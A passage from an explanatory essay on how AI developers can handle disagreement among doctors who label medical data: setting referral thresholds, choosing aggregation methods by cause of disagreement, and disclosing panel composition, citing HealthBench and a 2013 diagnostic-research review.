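The need for a single decision is a weaker reason to discard disagreement, because a hospital can train on all five verdicts and still set a rule for acting when the model is unsure. If missing a serious illness is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary urgent referral, the expected harms of referring and not referring are equal when the chance of serious illness is 1/11, or about 9%. The hospital should then refer anyone above that level.

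To use this rule, a developer has to ask the doctors a different question, because "refer urgently" combines an estimate of the danger with a view about how much danger is acceptable. All five doctors might think the patient has a 5% chance of cancer, but the three would refer anyone above 3% and the other two only above 10%. Weighting the doctors by reliability would then correct for mistakes about the patient that none of them made. A developer who asked separately for the probability and the threshold would see that the doctors agreed about the medicine and disagreed only about acceptable risk.

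### Matching the method to the disagreement

The right method depends both on why the doctors disagree and on what the developer wants from them.

| Why the doctors disagree | Role of the panel | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Some overlooked part of the message | Evidence | Discussion after private verdicts |
| The message omits the patient's age | Evidence or extension | Add the age, or train the model to ask |
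| "Urgently" has no definition | Extension | Rewrite the instructions to match company policy |
| Some doctors make more mistakes, independently of one another | Evidence | Reliability weighting, checked against known outcomes |
| The medicine is unsettled | Evidence | Soft labels or models of each expert, with an explanation for the user |
| They accept different risks | Authority | A representative jury and an agreed voting rule, or the patient's own choice |

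A method can defeat its purpose if it doesn't suit the labelers' role. If labelers have authority because they represent the public, reliability weighting would take influence away from people merely for holding minority views. If they are supposed to apply the company's policy, soft labels would preserve their misreadings of it.

The developer usually can't tell from the votes why doctors disagree, and most of the disagreement in HealthBench remains unexplained. A simple solution is to ask each doctor for a one-sentence reason before any discussion. In He and colleagues' study, labels with explanations also produced the best instructions.

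It makes sense to correct slips, missing facts and unclear instructions before using methods that preserve dissent, such as soft labels. Otherwise, the training target will mix real differences of opinion with mistakes the developer could easily have fixed.

### What to disclose about the panel

Medical researchers have faced the same problem when no single test can establish a diagnosis. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, a 2013 review, examined 81 studies that used a panel's diagnosis instead. Of these, 83% left out at least one important detail about the panel's methods. Where studies gave the panel's size, it was usually two or three people. Only 21% of the 81 studies reported how much the experts agreed. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether "consensus diagnosis" meant that the experts had held a discussion or was another name for a panel's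 verdict.

The review recommends reporting who was on the panel, what information its members received, how they reached decisions and how reproducible those decisions were. For an AI model, the description of the panel should cover the experts' specialties, countries, places of training and employers, and how the developer recruited them. It should also include how many candidates the developer rejected or dropped and why, because selection can create agreement among the experts who remain.

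The developer should publish the instructions and say who wrote them, whether the experts worked alone at first, and who set the weights in any rubric. If it used adjudicators, it should report how many there were, how many cases they decided and how often they chose each answer. It should also say what happened when it repeated cases or asked a second panel, or say that it did neither.

Experts may have written less of a target than its description suggests, so the developer should also record where each part came from. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, does this unusually well. It includes the intermediate versions of every conversation turn and criterion, tags showing where the text came from, and the physicians' reasons. These records show that 82.4% of the substantive changes proposed by a language model survived the physicians' review unchanged. Other physicians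 can also use them to judge disputed items again.

The most useful data to publish are the experts' individual verdicts from before any discussion, with a code in place of each name. Anyone could then replace a majority vote with a soft label, leave out one doctor, or test whether the specialists had outvoted the family doctors. The developer may have to describe the members of a small panel in broader categories, because "a heart surgeon from Iceland" could identify someone. HealthBench includes individual verdicts for its consensus criteria. These made Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis possible, but the lack of information about specialties limited it.
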